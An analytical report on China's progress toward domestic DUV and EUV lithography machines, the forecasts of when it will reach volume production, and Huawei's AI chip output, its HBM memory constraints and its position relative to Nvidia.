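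For the prototype, the team has salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the real buyer. Two sources said the prototype also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. ASML told Reuters it had never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so the salvaged ASML parts must have come either from DUV machines or from EUV equipment outside the country. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble EUV and DUV components while cameras film their desks, and they earn a bonus when they succeed.

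The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved, which employ thousands of engineers. Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress. Employees on Huawei's chip teams often sleep at work during the week, and the company keeps the teams apart so that few people know the whole plan. According to Xataka's *Zeiss asegura que China va 15 años por detrás de sus ópticas* (September 2026), the Harbin Institute of Technology is responsible for the light source, the Changchun Institute of Optics for the optics and SMEE for the final assembly.

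Optics are the main reason the prototype lags behind ASML's machines. The Changchun institute made the machine operational by feeding EUV light into its optical system, but that system still needs significant refinement. The team has struggled to obtain mirrors like Zeiss's, which take months to make. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that the project would have made meaningful progress if the light source was powerful and reliable enough and did not cause too much contamination. The tin that gives off the light also leaves debris that dirties the mirrors, so they reflect less light. Reuters' sources gave no figures for power, overlay, uptime or speed.

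Public reports have changed little since then. In July 2026 The Straits Times still described the prototype as years from production. In August James reported that it had made no chips, and Xataka reported the same in September. In October Yu confirmed on the record that Chinese research teams and companies were working on their own EUV equipment, but did not say how far they had got. China has kept the project secret, so a lack of announcements is only weak evidence that the work has stalled.

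Frank Rohmund of Zeiss said at a Taiwanese industry conference in September that China's lithography optics were 15 years behind his company's. Zeiss benefits from seeming hard to catch, but Xataka finds the claim consistent with what is publicly known about China's progress. A gap of exactly 15 years would put Chinese optics where Zeiss's were in 2011. ASML's customers had received sample EUV machines five years before that, so the gap is compatible with a machine that prints patterns but much harder to reconcile with one that makes chips in volume.

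### The Langdao light source

In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source at an industrial fair in Shanghai. Researchers from a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University founded the company in 2024, and its investors include SMIC's investment arm, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). The source works much like ASML's, firing a laser at droplets of tin.

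Langdao claims an output of more than 15 watts, over 100 hours of continuous running and 90% domestic components. These figures come only from the company, which did not switch the source on at the fair. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that Langdao has not explained whether the 90% refers to the number of parts or their value.

Tom's Hardware also suspects that Langdao measured the 15 watts at the plasma, the glowing ball of tin. ASML measures power at the intermediate focus, where light leaves the source and enters the rest of the machine. A mirror collects the light between those two points, and much of it is lost. Langdao's other figures support the suspicion. It lists a 1,000-watt laser and a conversion efficiency (the share of laser power that becomes usable EUV light) of more than 2%. At 2%, the plasma would emit 20 watts, and even a mirror that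 caught all of it would reflect only about 70%, or 14 watts. Delivering 15 watts at the intermediate focus would require an efficiency well above 2% or an implausibly good mirror. If a third of the light got through, the figure comparable to ASML's would be nearer 5 to 7 watts.

Two more of its specifications suggest that its beam is too weak to expose whole wafers, though an instrument that inspects small areas could use it. Langdao gives a brightness of 100 watts per square millimetre per steradian (a unit of solid angle) and an étendue of 0.001 square millimetre-steradians (a measure that combines the beam's area with how widely it spreads). Multiplying the two gives the beam's power, so if both figures describe the same beam, it carries 0.1 watts.

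ASML's sources were once this weak. Its early demonstration machines had about 10 watts at the intermediate focus in 2007, and Cymer's sources delivered up to 11 watts during exposure in 2012. Cymer reached about 40 watts in 2013, and 250-watt-class sources followed in 2018 and 2019, when volume production began. ASML's recent machines use 600 watts to expose about 220 wafers an hour, according to Jacobs in *ASML pushes EUV power to 1,000 watts*. If speed fell in proportion to power, 15 watts would allow five or six wafers an hour and 5 watts fewer than two. These estimates are for a single layer and assume that the rest of the machine is as good as ASML's.

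Langdao cannot get from 15 watts to 250 by adjusting its current source. ASML's lasers hit the tin with tens of kilowatts, according to Hardwareluxx, while Langdao's delivers one kilowatt. ASML's lasers also strike 50,000 droplets a second, while Langdao's fires at most 20,000 times a second. Stronger sources create problems elsewhere in the machine. For its planned 1,000-watt source, ASML is designing new optics, faster stages and a new system to remove the extra tin debris, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*. Langdao is developing a more powerful source, but it has only demonstrated the principle and has not disclosed the output.

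The table sets the three Chinese projects beside ASML's EUV machines.

| | Yuliangsheng and Aishengna immersion DUV | Shenzhen EUV prototype | Langdao EUV source | ASML EUV machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source power | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Over 15 W, probably at the plasma | 600 W at the intermediate focus |
| Optics | Zeiss lenses, perhaps second-hand | Need significant refinement | No complete collection system shown | Zeiss mirrors |
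| Alignment | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Does not apply | Wafer stage accurate to under 1 nm |
| Uptime | Reportedly less reliable than ASML's | Not disclosed | Over 100 hours at a stretch | Good enough for volume production |
| Wafers an hour | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Does not apply | About 220 |
| Chips made | Perhaps 7 nm-class test chips | None that worked | None | Commercial chips since 2019 |
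| Evidence | Unnamed sources, some company records | Unnamed sources | The maker's word | ASML, and chips on sale |

South Korean specialists saw the Langdao announcement partly as politics. Ahn told Jo that China might be trying to persuade the United States that export restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, said state-backed projects have to show results and publicity helps them raise money. Ahn compared the source to one from Esol, a South Korean firm that makes EUV sources for inspection equipment and has printed a pattern with its own source. He said such an achievement meant little for commercial chip production.

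Tom's Hardware suggests that Langdao's EUV light source, though weak, could help Chinese firms develop the light-sensitive coatings that EUV needs, study how to inspect masks, and test mirrors and other optics. Without it, they would have to wait for a complete machine or for time on the one in Shenzhen.

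## Forecasts of when China will make its own lithography machines in volume

Published forecasts of when China will have its own advanced lithography machines run from 2026 to the 2040s. Much of the spread comes from forecasters predicting different events, though they also disagree about how fast Chinese engineers can work. Some predict the first working chip from a laboratory machine, others the first machine that a fab buys, and others a fleet of machines making chips at a profit. These events can be more than a decade apart, as they were for ASML's EUV machines.

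### Who expects what, and when

Several of the earliest dates come from people in or near the Chinese programme. Two people with knowledge of the Shenzhen EUV prototype told Reuters in December 2025 that the government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Langdao promises a commercial version of its EUV light source in three to five years, according to Jo. TrendForce repeats a 2025 report that Huawei was testing a different kind of EUV system and aimed to manufacture at full scale in 2026, though nothing published since suggests that it has.

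The most detailed forecast is *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and the blog The Substrate. It predicts when Chinese immersion DUV machines good enough for 7-nanometre chips and Chinese EUV machines good enough for 5-nanometre chips will enter large-scale commercial use. It also collects other forecasts, including one by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis and a Financial Times report on Yuliangsheng's production target.

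In September, analysts at the bank UBS said they expected immersion DUV to reach high-volume manufacturing in China fairly soon but saw no viable Chinese alternative to ASML's EUV machines within ten years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Frank Rohmund of Zeiss told Kyriasoglou and Engle, in *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*, that 15 years for EUV was a "reasonable assumption", though he said China's progress was hard to quantify. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is far more optimistic about China, saying "They are going to get there by 2030" in an interview reported in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*.

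Two South Korean specialists disagree. Kwon Seok-joon of Sungkyunkwan University thinks a "Chinese ASML" could emerge within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, the Hanyang University EUV specialist who doubted Langdao, thinks China could demonstrate an EUV machine once but probably won't have one fit for high-volume manufacturing by then, according to NewKerala's *China's EUV Dream Faces Decade-Long Delay, Report Warns* (2026).

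The table converts forecasts such as "within a decade" into calendar years.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a Huawei test system | 2025 | Full-scale manufacturing with EUV | 2026 |
| Yuliangsheng's reported target | September 2025 | Mass production of its immersion DUV machine | 2027 at the earliest |
| Beijing's reported target | December 2025 | Working chips from the Shenzhen EUV prototype | 2028 |
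| People close to that project | December 2025 | The same | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel | March 2026 | Fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines | By 2030 |
| Kwon Seok-joon | March 2026 | A "Chinese ASML" | By 2036 |
| Ahn Jin-ho | April 2026 | EUV machine for high-volume manufacturing | Probably after 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use of immersion DUV at 7 nm | Mid-2030s |
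| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use of EUV at 5 nm | Late 2030s |
| UBS | September 2026 | High-volume manufacturing of immersion DUV | 2028–2031 |
| UBS | September 2026 | Viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines | After 2036 |
| Frank Rohmund | September 2026 | EUV machines | About 2041 |
| Jensen Huang | September 2026 | Advanced lithography, undefined | By 2030 |
| Langdao | October 2026 | Commercial EUV light source | 2029–2031 |

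Some of the disagreement comes from inaccurate secondhand reports. A Korea Herald article relayed by NewKerala gives China's 2028 target as mass production and calls it highly improbable, but Reuters' sources had spoken only of working chips from a prototype. TrendForce put "by 2030" in its headline about Kwon, who had said "within a decade". TNW's headline changed UBS's ten years to "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

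Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, often estimates how far China is behind the West. Because of the EUV ban, he said in an interview reported in Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*, "China will lag 10 to 15 years behind the West". He gave the same range again in November 2026, according to ifeng's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). This is a lag, not a forecast, and it would give a date for Chinese EUV only if China moved at exactly the West's old pace. It also fits the machines better than the chips, since SMIC's best process is about five years behind the TSMC process it most resembles.

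ASML and Zeiss have an interest in reassuring investors that China is far behind. ASML's shares fell 8% on the day of the first report that China was producing immersion machines. But executives at both companies also argue that export restrictions push China to innovate, and that argument would be stronger if they described China as close behind. On balance, these interests probably make their estimates of how long China will take somewhat too long.

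### ASML's own path

Only ASML has sold EUV machines, so its history is the natural baseline. Commercial development began in 1997, when a consortium called EUV LLC formed, and ASML joined in 1999. It had a working prototype in 2001 and shipped its Alpha Demo Tools from 2006 to 2008. Its first full prototype, the NXE:3100, followed in 2010. The first machine intended for high-volume production, the NXE:3400B, began shipping in 2017. Samsung and TSMC used EUV commercially at 7 nanometres in 2019, and TSMC used it at 5 nanometres in 2020.

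Most of the delay after 2010 came from making the machine fast and reliable enough, and the main obstacle was its light source. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML and its subsidiary Cymer took about six years to raise the source from 11 watts to between 125 and 150, which was still too weak for volume production. Langdao, whose source is probably below 11 watts by the same measure, has set a schedule of three to five years. Even if it meets this, its source is unlikely to be strong enough for a production machine.

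ASML's immersion machines, first shipped in 2004, took less time but also needed a long period of correction. *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* (Raaijmakers, 2026) reports that the first wafers exposed on ASML's immersion prototypes had more than 30,000 defects. The wafer moves quickly under a small puddle of water, which creates bubbles that spoil the image. ASML patented a curtain of carbon dioxide gas that helps hold the water in place. The NXT:1950i, the first of its main line of immersion machines, followed in 2009. The NXT:1980Di of 2015 could make 7-nanometre chips with multi-patterning, and TSMC began commercial production at 7 nanometres with immersion DUV in 2018.

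### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project takes the number of years a stage took ASML or the industry and adds it to a Chinese starting point. Its industry method starts from the beginning of an effort, such as the founding of SMEE. Its product method matches the best current Chinese machine to an old ASML one and assumes that China will need as long as ASML did from there. For each method, the project picks an early and a late date and treats the midpoint as its median.

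| Machine and method | Years the stage took elsewhere | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, industry | 30 (first industry research machine, 1988, to TSMC's 7 nm, 2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV, industry | 27 (ASML's first 248 nm machine, 1991, to 2018) | SMEE's first 248 nm machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, product | 8 (2007 to the NXT:1980Di, 2015) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
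| Immersion DUV, product | 11 (2007 to TSMC's 7 nm, 2018) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry | 23 (EUV LLC, 1997, to TSMC's 5 nm, 2020) | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | 23 (the same) | Huawei's entry into the effort, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product | 12 (demo machine of 2008 to 2020) | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, product | 14 (demo machine of 2006 to 2020) | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

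The product method deserves more weight. The industry method counts the years since a firm started, regardless of its progress. SMEE was founded to build DUV machines and by 2026 had no record of commercial immersion sales, yet the method would give 2032 even if SMEE had spent those years idle. The product method is based on what China can build, although each year of error in matching a Chinese machine to an ASML one shifts the forecast by a year. The match between Yuliangsheng and ASML in 2007 relies on unconfirmed press reports. If Yuliangsheng's prototype is closer to ASML's first immersion machine, from 2004, the range for immersion DUV becomes 2036 to 2039.

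The baseline for immersion DUV is probably also too long because it includes time chipmakers spent developing a 7-nanometre process. TSMC started 7-nanometre production in 2018, three years after the NXT:1980Di became available. Chipmakers move from one process class to the next every few years, and in 2009 nobody was ready to make 7-nanometre chips with any machine. SMIC already runs such a process on ASML's machines, so a Chinese toolmaker does not have to wait for its customer to develop one. This reason does not apply to EUV, because ASML's customers could not use its EUV machines for volume production until the light source was strong enough.

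Using ASML as the only baseline also assumes that China will succeed, so it can suggest when but not whether. Nikon and Canon dominated lithography but never built a commercial EUV machine. China's own record is worse than ASML's. SMEE built a prototype of a dry 193-nanometre machine in 2011 but has not sold any commercially. Its earlier 248-nanometre machine brought in about $50 million before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest.

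UBS instead compared patents on light sources and lasers. Its analysts put China where ASML was in 2004, 15 years before mass production with EUV. Adding 15 years to 2026 gives 2041, the same as Rohmund's estimate and a little later than the AI Futures product range. Patents are an uncertain guide, because a secret programme may not file them and a follower can file them for ideas it has read about but cannot yet build. The agreement is still some evidence for these dates, since UBS did not rely on the reports about the Shenzhen machine.

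### What could make China faster or slower than ASML

China's biggest advantage is knowing which design works. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin, and China can skip that step. Chinese engineers can also learn from ASML's patents how it solved its problems. Raaijmakers suggests that they may have studied the gas curtain in this way, and even a solution they could not legally copy would help them find an alternative.

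China recruits experts from abroad for know-how that patents don't contain. Their signing bonuses started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), according to Reuters. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, seven experts rated skilled people as about as important to China's equipment industry as investment, blueprints and access to machines combined. SMIC gained global standing under Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung and brought engineers with him.

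Funding also matters, although ASML had enough of it. The third phase of China's main chip fund has $48 billion, and lithography is one of its targets. ASML's suppliers needed a business case before they would invest, whereas Chinese suppliers have a government that wants the machine at any cost. They may also have demand for more than 100 EUV machines a year, far more than ASML had when it began selling them.

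AI's effect on the schedule is the hardest to estimate. The AI Futures Project expects AI to help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine and with simulations that replace some physical tests. Better AI might also plan experiments well. But a mirror takes months to make, and engineers can only learn how long a light source lasts by running it. By 2030, AI could greatly shorten the design work but not most of the testing.

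China might also avoid using ASML's type of light source. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator and have reportedly received money for a test site at Xiongan, near Beijing. If this worked, it would solve the problem of source power, but China would still need mirrors, wafer stages and a way to combine them.

Optics are likely to take the longest. ASML and Zeiss, the only companies that have made EUV optics, had money and a working EUV machine when they set out to build its successor, High-NA (named for its larger numerical aperture). They still needed more than eight years to redesign the optics and illumination, according to Nikkei Asia. Zeiss takes a year to make the optical system for one High-NA machine.

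Chinese firms also have under 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coatings that DUV machines need, and they have barely begun work on coatings for EUV. Market share alone may be a poor guide to how soon China could make its own, because a government can concentrate on one product. Groves misjudged how soon the Soviets would build the bomb because he relied on the general state of their industry. But Chinese machines that used imported Japanese coatings would remain exposed to export controls.

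ASML improved its EUV machines with close help from its customers. TSMC's head of EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team", and TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep the work going. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had ever dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its fab. SMIC has since run trials of domestic machines, but it has less experience than TSMC had, and its engineers may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused a bad wafer.

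The AI Futures Project does not turn these factors into a number, but a rough estimate based on the Shenzhen prototype is that China will probably begin commercial EUV production between 2034 and 2039. Reuters describes the prototype as the result of a six-year government initiative, while the industry took nine to eleven years to get from the 1997 consortium to ASML's demo machines. China therefore reached this stage in roughly a third less time, helped by salvaged ASML parts. If it also cut a third from the 12 to 14 years that ASML then took to reach commercial production, it would get there in 2033 or 2034. That is probably too early, because copying and salvaging parts help much less with making the light source stronger and the mirrors smoother than with building a first prototype.

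### Did the July 2026 reports overturn the forecast?

News that China had begun making immersion DUV machines came five weeks after the AI Futures forecast. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented this as a refutation of the forecast and emphasized how soon the news had followed.

The forecast is for machines making 7-nanometre chips on a large commercial scale, while the news was about a first handful of machines, which still needed further testing, according to The Straits Times. The AI Futures Project already knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027. It assumed that the machine would resemble ASML's NXT:1950i of 2009, after which ASML needed another six to nine years to reach the forecast milestone. Adding six to nine years to 2027 gives 2033 to 2036, the same as the project's forecast range for the product. If the machines of 2026 are already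 as good as the NXT:1950i, the range moves one year earlier.

Raaijmakers, who founded the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, thinks the five machines are most likely only working prototypes. He suspects they print a handful of wafers an hour, because Chinese sources talk about precision and hardly ever about speed. A commercial machine needs to print about 100, and ASML's best immersion scanners print well over 300. At higher speed the bubbles return and the wafer stage becomes less accurate. Press reports in late 2023 said SMEE was finishing a 28-nanometre immersion machine, but nobody has since shown that it makes chips in volume.

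So the reports are evidence for a forecast at the early end of the AI Futures range. The evidence would be much stronger if SMIC put 20 such machines into its production lines in 2027 and kept them there. The AI Futures Project considers adoption by chipmakers the best signal and advises paying little attention to announcements.

### From a finished machine to a working fab

Forecasts that seem far apart differ less once they are adjusted to refer to the same event, such as delivery or wide use. Chipmakers need time to qualify a machine, which means proving on real wafers that it is accurate and reliable enough for production. According to Tom's Hardware, immersion machines delivered in 2026 are unlikely to be in wide use before 2028 or 2029. It takes years to calibrate new machines to match the ASML machines already in a fab, so that one machine can print a layer on top of another's. Raaijmakers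 gives this as one reason Nikon never took much business from ASML, even though its machines were cheaper and at least as capable.

UBS's dates could therefore be two or three years later, depending on what its analysts meant. 联合早报's *瑞银：中国未来十年料难赶上ASML顶尖光刻技术* reports the forecast as China being able to manufacture the machines on a large scale in two to five years. Allowing time to qualify them, the machines would be making chips in volume between 2030 and 2034, which overlaps with the AI Futures range of 2033 to 2036. A group of Chinese academics and chip executives has suggested a similar pace, with a trial line making 7-nanometre chips entirely on domestic equipment during the five-year plan that ends in 2030. All three are consistent with large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV machines at 7 nanometres in perhaps 2031 to 2035.

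The same adjustment makes Beijing's EUV target look less radical. Suppose the Shenzhen prototype makes working chips in 2028, or in 2030 as the insiders expect, and that this puts it level with ASML's full prototype of 2010. ASML needed ten more years to reach commercial 5-nanometre production. If China took a third less time, it would need about seven years and get there between 2035 and 2037. The insiders' date therefore implies almost the same timing as the AI Futures forecast, although it sounds years earlier. Patel's forecast of "pre-commercial" EUV by 2030 is also compatible with this timing, because ASML's machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

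An experienced builder can be quicker. Nikkei Asia wrote in 2025 that ASML was shipping High-NA machines to Intel and TSMC for field trials. By September 2026, Intel was using them in volume manufacturing, according to TechInsights' *UV's Geopolitical Horizons*. TSMC was still working toward that. Intel already had years of experience making chips with EUV, which no Chinese fab will have when its first EUV machine arrives.

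Matching ASML's output would take even longer. ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025, expects to deliver about 65 in 2026 and is aiming for more than 80 in 2027. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML* reports that it also plans to raise its output of immersion machines, now about 130 a year, by 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% in 2028, which would bring it to about 220 a year. If China made 20 immersion machines in 2027 and doubled its output every year, it would make 160 in 2030 and pass ASML's 2028 level only in 2031. That growth would be very fast for a product whose parts are already late.

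But China can make more AI chips without rivalling ASML. The 25 or so machines planned for 2026 and 2027 would support 18,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres if each printed 100 wafers an hour, ran 40% of the time and exposed each wafer 40 times. That is close to the low estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity at the start of 2026. At five wafers an hour, the same machines would support 900 wafers a month. Some of the machines will go to Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, so SMIC would get only part of that capacity.

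## Huawei's AI chip output compared with Nvidia's

In 2026 Huawei will probably make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, but together they will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output more than SMIC's wafer capacity does. Several banks expect Chinese companies to supply most of China's market by 2030, and one expects them to exceed its demand as early as 2028. These forecasts are at least partly compatible with the low estimates of Huawei's output, because Chinese companies could meet domestic demand and still produce a small share of the world's computing power.

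### Chips made and computing power per chip

Analysts compare the two companies by adding up, for every type of chip:

output = chips made × computing power per chip

Epoch AI measures chip output in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. It divides the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do each second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Huawei's Ascend 950 can do 1,000 trillion, so it counts as about half an H100. The older Ascend 910C has no native 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on 16-bit calculations and counts it as about 0.8 of an H100. The table splits Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 by chip and by source of memory.

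| Chip | Made in 2026 | Memory | Output in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |
| All Huawei | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |
| All Nvidia | 5.9 million | HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 23 million |

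The average Huawei chip has 0.6 times the computing power of an H100, and the average Nvidia chip has 3.9 times, so although Huawei produces a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, they provide 3.8% as much computing power. At the extremes of Epoch AI's range, that figure reaches 6%.

Huawei looks like a much closer rival to Nvidia when only the number of chips is compared. The research firm IDC found that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026 and Nvidia shipped 678,000, according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. To reach Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 more in the second half, which is plausible because the 950DT is not due until the last quarter.

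A chip's specifications can mislead as well. The 950 is weaker than the 910C it replaces because Huawei shrank the two processor dies in each chip from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably to improve yield. If 40% of the larger dies work, 57% of the smaller ones would at the same defect rate. Before packaging losses, one wafer would then yield enough working dies for about 16 of the older chips or 41 of the newer ones. A wafer of the newer chips would therefore provide about 60% more computing power.

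All these figures describe peak performance, and Huawei's chips fall further short of their peak than Nvidia's do. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, researchers at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek concluded that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. If all of Huawei's 2026 output fell short by the same proportion, it would equal about 670,000 H100s, or 3% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI attributes much of the shortfall to CANN, Huawei's software for programming the chips, which is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run of its R2 model on Ascend chips even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

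Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, links 8,192, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Epoch AI considers networking Huawei's most competitive area, because a good network lets developers use more of each chip's capacity. But networking does not increase the chips' total computing power, and putting more chips in each system leaves fewer for others. Even under McGuire's most generous assumptions, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027.

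### Huawei's chips through 2031

Huawei published the specifications below in September 2025, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

| Chip | Release | Computing power (H100 = 1) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 1 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 2 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

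Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia through 2030. Huawei's 970, for example, should come close to the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. The lag looks slightly longer for Huawei's 950, which has half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, a chip that was already four years old when the 950 came out.

The performance ratio between Nvidia's best chips and Huawei's is growing, even though Huawei's lag in years is fairly steady, because Nvidia's recent improvements have been so large. On 4-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use to run models, Nvidia's B300 performs nearly seven times as many operations per second as Huawei's 950, and its successor, Rubin, performs 17.5 times as many. SMIC's process cannot close that gap. Huawei promises that its 970 will have four times the performance of the 950, but Epoch AI expects the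 970 to move to SMIC's N+4 process, which would raise transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and both increase the risk of losing a whole expensive chip to one fault.

In September 2026 Huawei split the Ascend 960 into two versions, with the training version, the 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT is now due three quarters earlier than planned, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), but Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

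Epoch AI made its estimates before this change, but the change may not raise Huawei's output while memory is scarce. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory each, less than the version in the table. If the 960DT keeps the 288 gigabytes announced in 2025, it needs three times as much memory for twice the computing power. The same supply of HBM would then be enough for only a third as many 960DTs as 950DTs, with a third less computing power in total.

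Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, its method of stacking dies, to reach its density target for 2031, but it will not use the method in an AI chip until 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chips, expected in 2028, will reportedly also stack dies made on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. Two layers made on that process would fit more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of chip area, compared with 137 million for a single layer made on N+4.

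Stacking large dies also multiplies losses from defects. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI dies made at the same defect rate would. If the dies were paired without testing them first, half the phone stacks would work but only about 1% of the AI stacks. Testing and smaller dies would reduce the loss, as they do for ordinary chips, but Huawei still has to show that it can bond hot, high-power processors in quantity.

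### Two estimates of Huawei's share

In December 2025, McGuire estimated the computing power of Huawei's and Nvidia's chip output by multiplying the performance of each chip on their published roadmaps by an assumed number of chips. In his high case for Huawei, the company makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, while Nvidia makes 4.5 million, 6.75 million and about 10.1 million. Huawei's computing power is then 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls even though Huawei's chip count grows fivefold, because Nvidia also makes more chips and each new generation is much more powerful. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and the percentage falls from under 3% to 1%.

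McGuire adds that if Huawei increased production a hundredfold "between now and 2027", it would still have less than half of Nvidia's output. The increase has to be measured from Huawei's 2025 production of 800,000 chips. A hundred times that is 80 million chips, which would have about 40% of Nvidia's computing power in 2027, since 4 million chips would have 2%. A hundred times the 2027 figure of 4 million would be 400 million chips, with twice Nvidia's computing power. In ChinaTalk's interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire said Huawei would need about 200 million chips in 2027 to equal Nvidia, which implies the same proportions.

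McGuire's high case looks closer to the truth than his median one. He described 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had forecast 805,000 three months earlier, and Epoch AI also estimates 800,000. The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 for the whole year was almost certainly too low, since IDC counted more than 300,000 shipments in the first half. For 2026, McGuire's high case and Epoch AI's median both put Huawei's output at about 4% of Nvidia's. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates rely on the manufacturers' specifications, and neither McGuire nor Epoch AI could see Huawei's production records.

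Both also compare Huawei only with Nvidia, which does not make all of the world's AI chips. McGuire estimates that Google's 2025 chips had 34% as much total computing power as Nvidia's. If that ratio held in 2026, and if Huawei makes 80% of China's AI computing power, as Epoch AI assumes, Chinese companies would make about 3.4% of the combined total for Nvidia, Google and China. Adding AMD's and Amazon's chips would bring China's share closer to 3%. That may still be enough to matter to an agreement that forbids training particular models.

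### The memory shortage

Huawei has relied heavily on parts made outside China. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei in violation of export controls. Epoch AI estimates that the wafers were worth about $500 million and says Huawei bought them through a shell company, Sophgo. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory.

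China built up its stock of memory just as quickly. The United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in between. Patel and colleagues put the total stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. Smuggling continues, but its scale is very uncertain. Epoch AI inferred the scale from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result speculative.

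SMIC's wafers are much less scarce than memory. At 41 good chips a wafer, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s expected in 2026 would need about 2,200 wafers a month, about a tenth of the low estimate for SMIC's advanced capacity. A lower yield might double the number of wafers needed. Phone chips and other designers' AI chips compete for the remaining wafers, which explains why customers complain about SMIC even though memory limits Huawei first.

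China's main hope for HBM is CXMT, a memory maker based in Hefei. It makes ordinary memory in large volumes, and Patel and colleagues expected it to have nearly 15% of the world's capacity to make DRAM, the kind of memory used in HBM, in 2026. Making HBM is harder because the factory has to thin the memory dies, drill connections through them and stack them without ruining any. CXMT is probably making stacks of eight layers while the foreign leaders make twelve or more, and Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind. SemiAnalysis expects the number of wafers CXMT starts for HBM each month to rise from 5,000 in late 2025 to 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the resulting memory at first and 65% by 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it.

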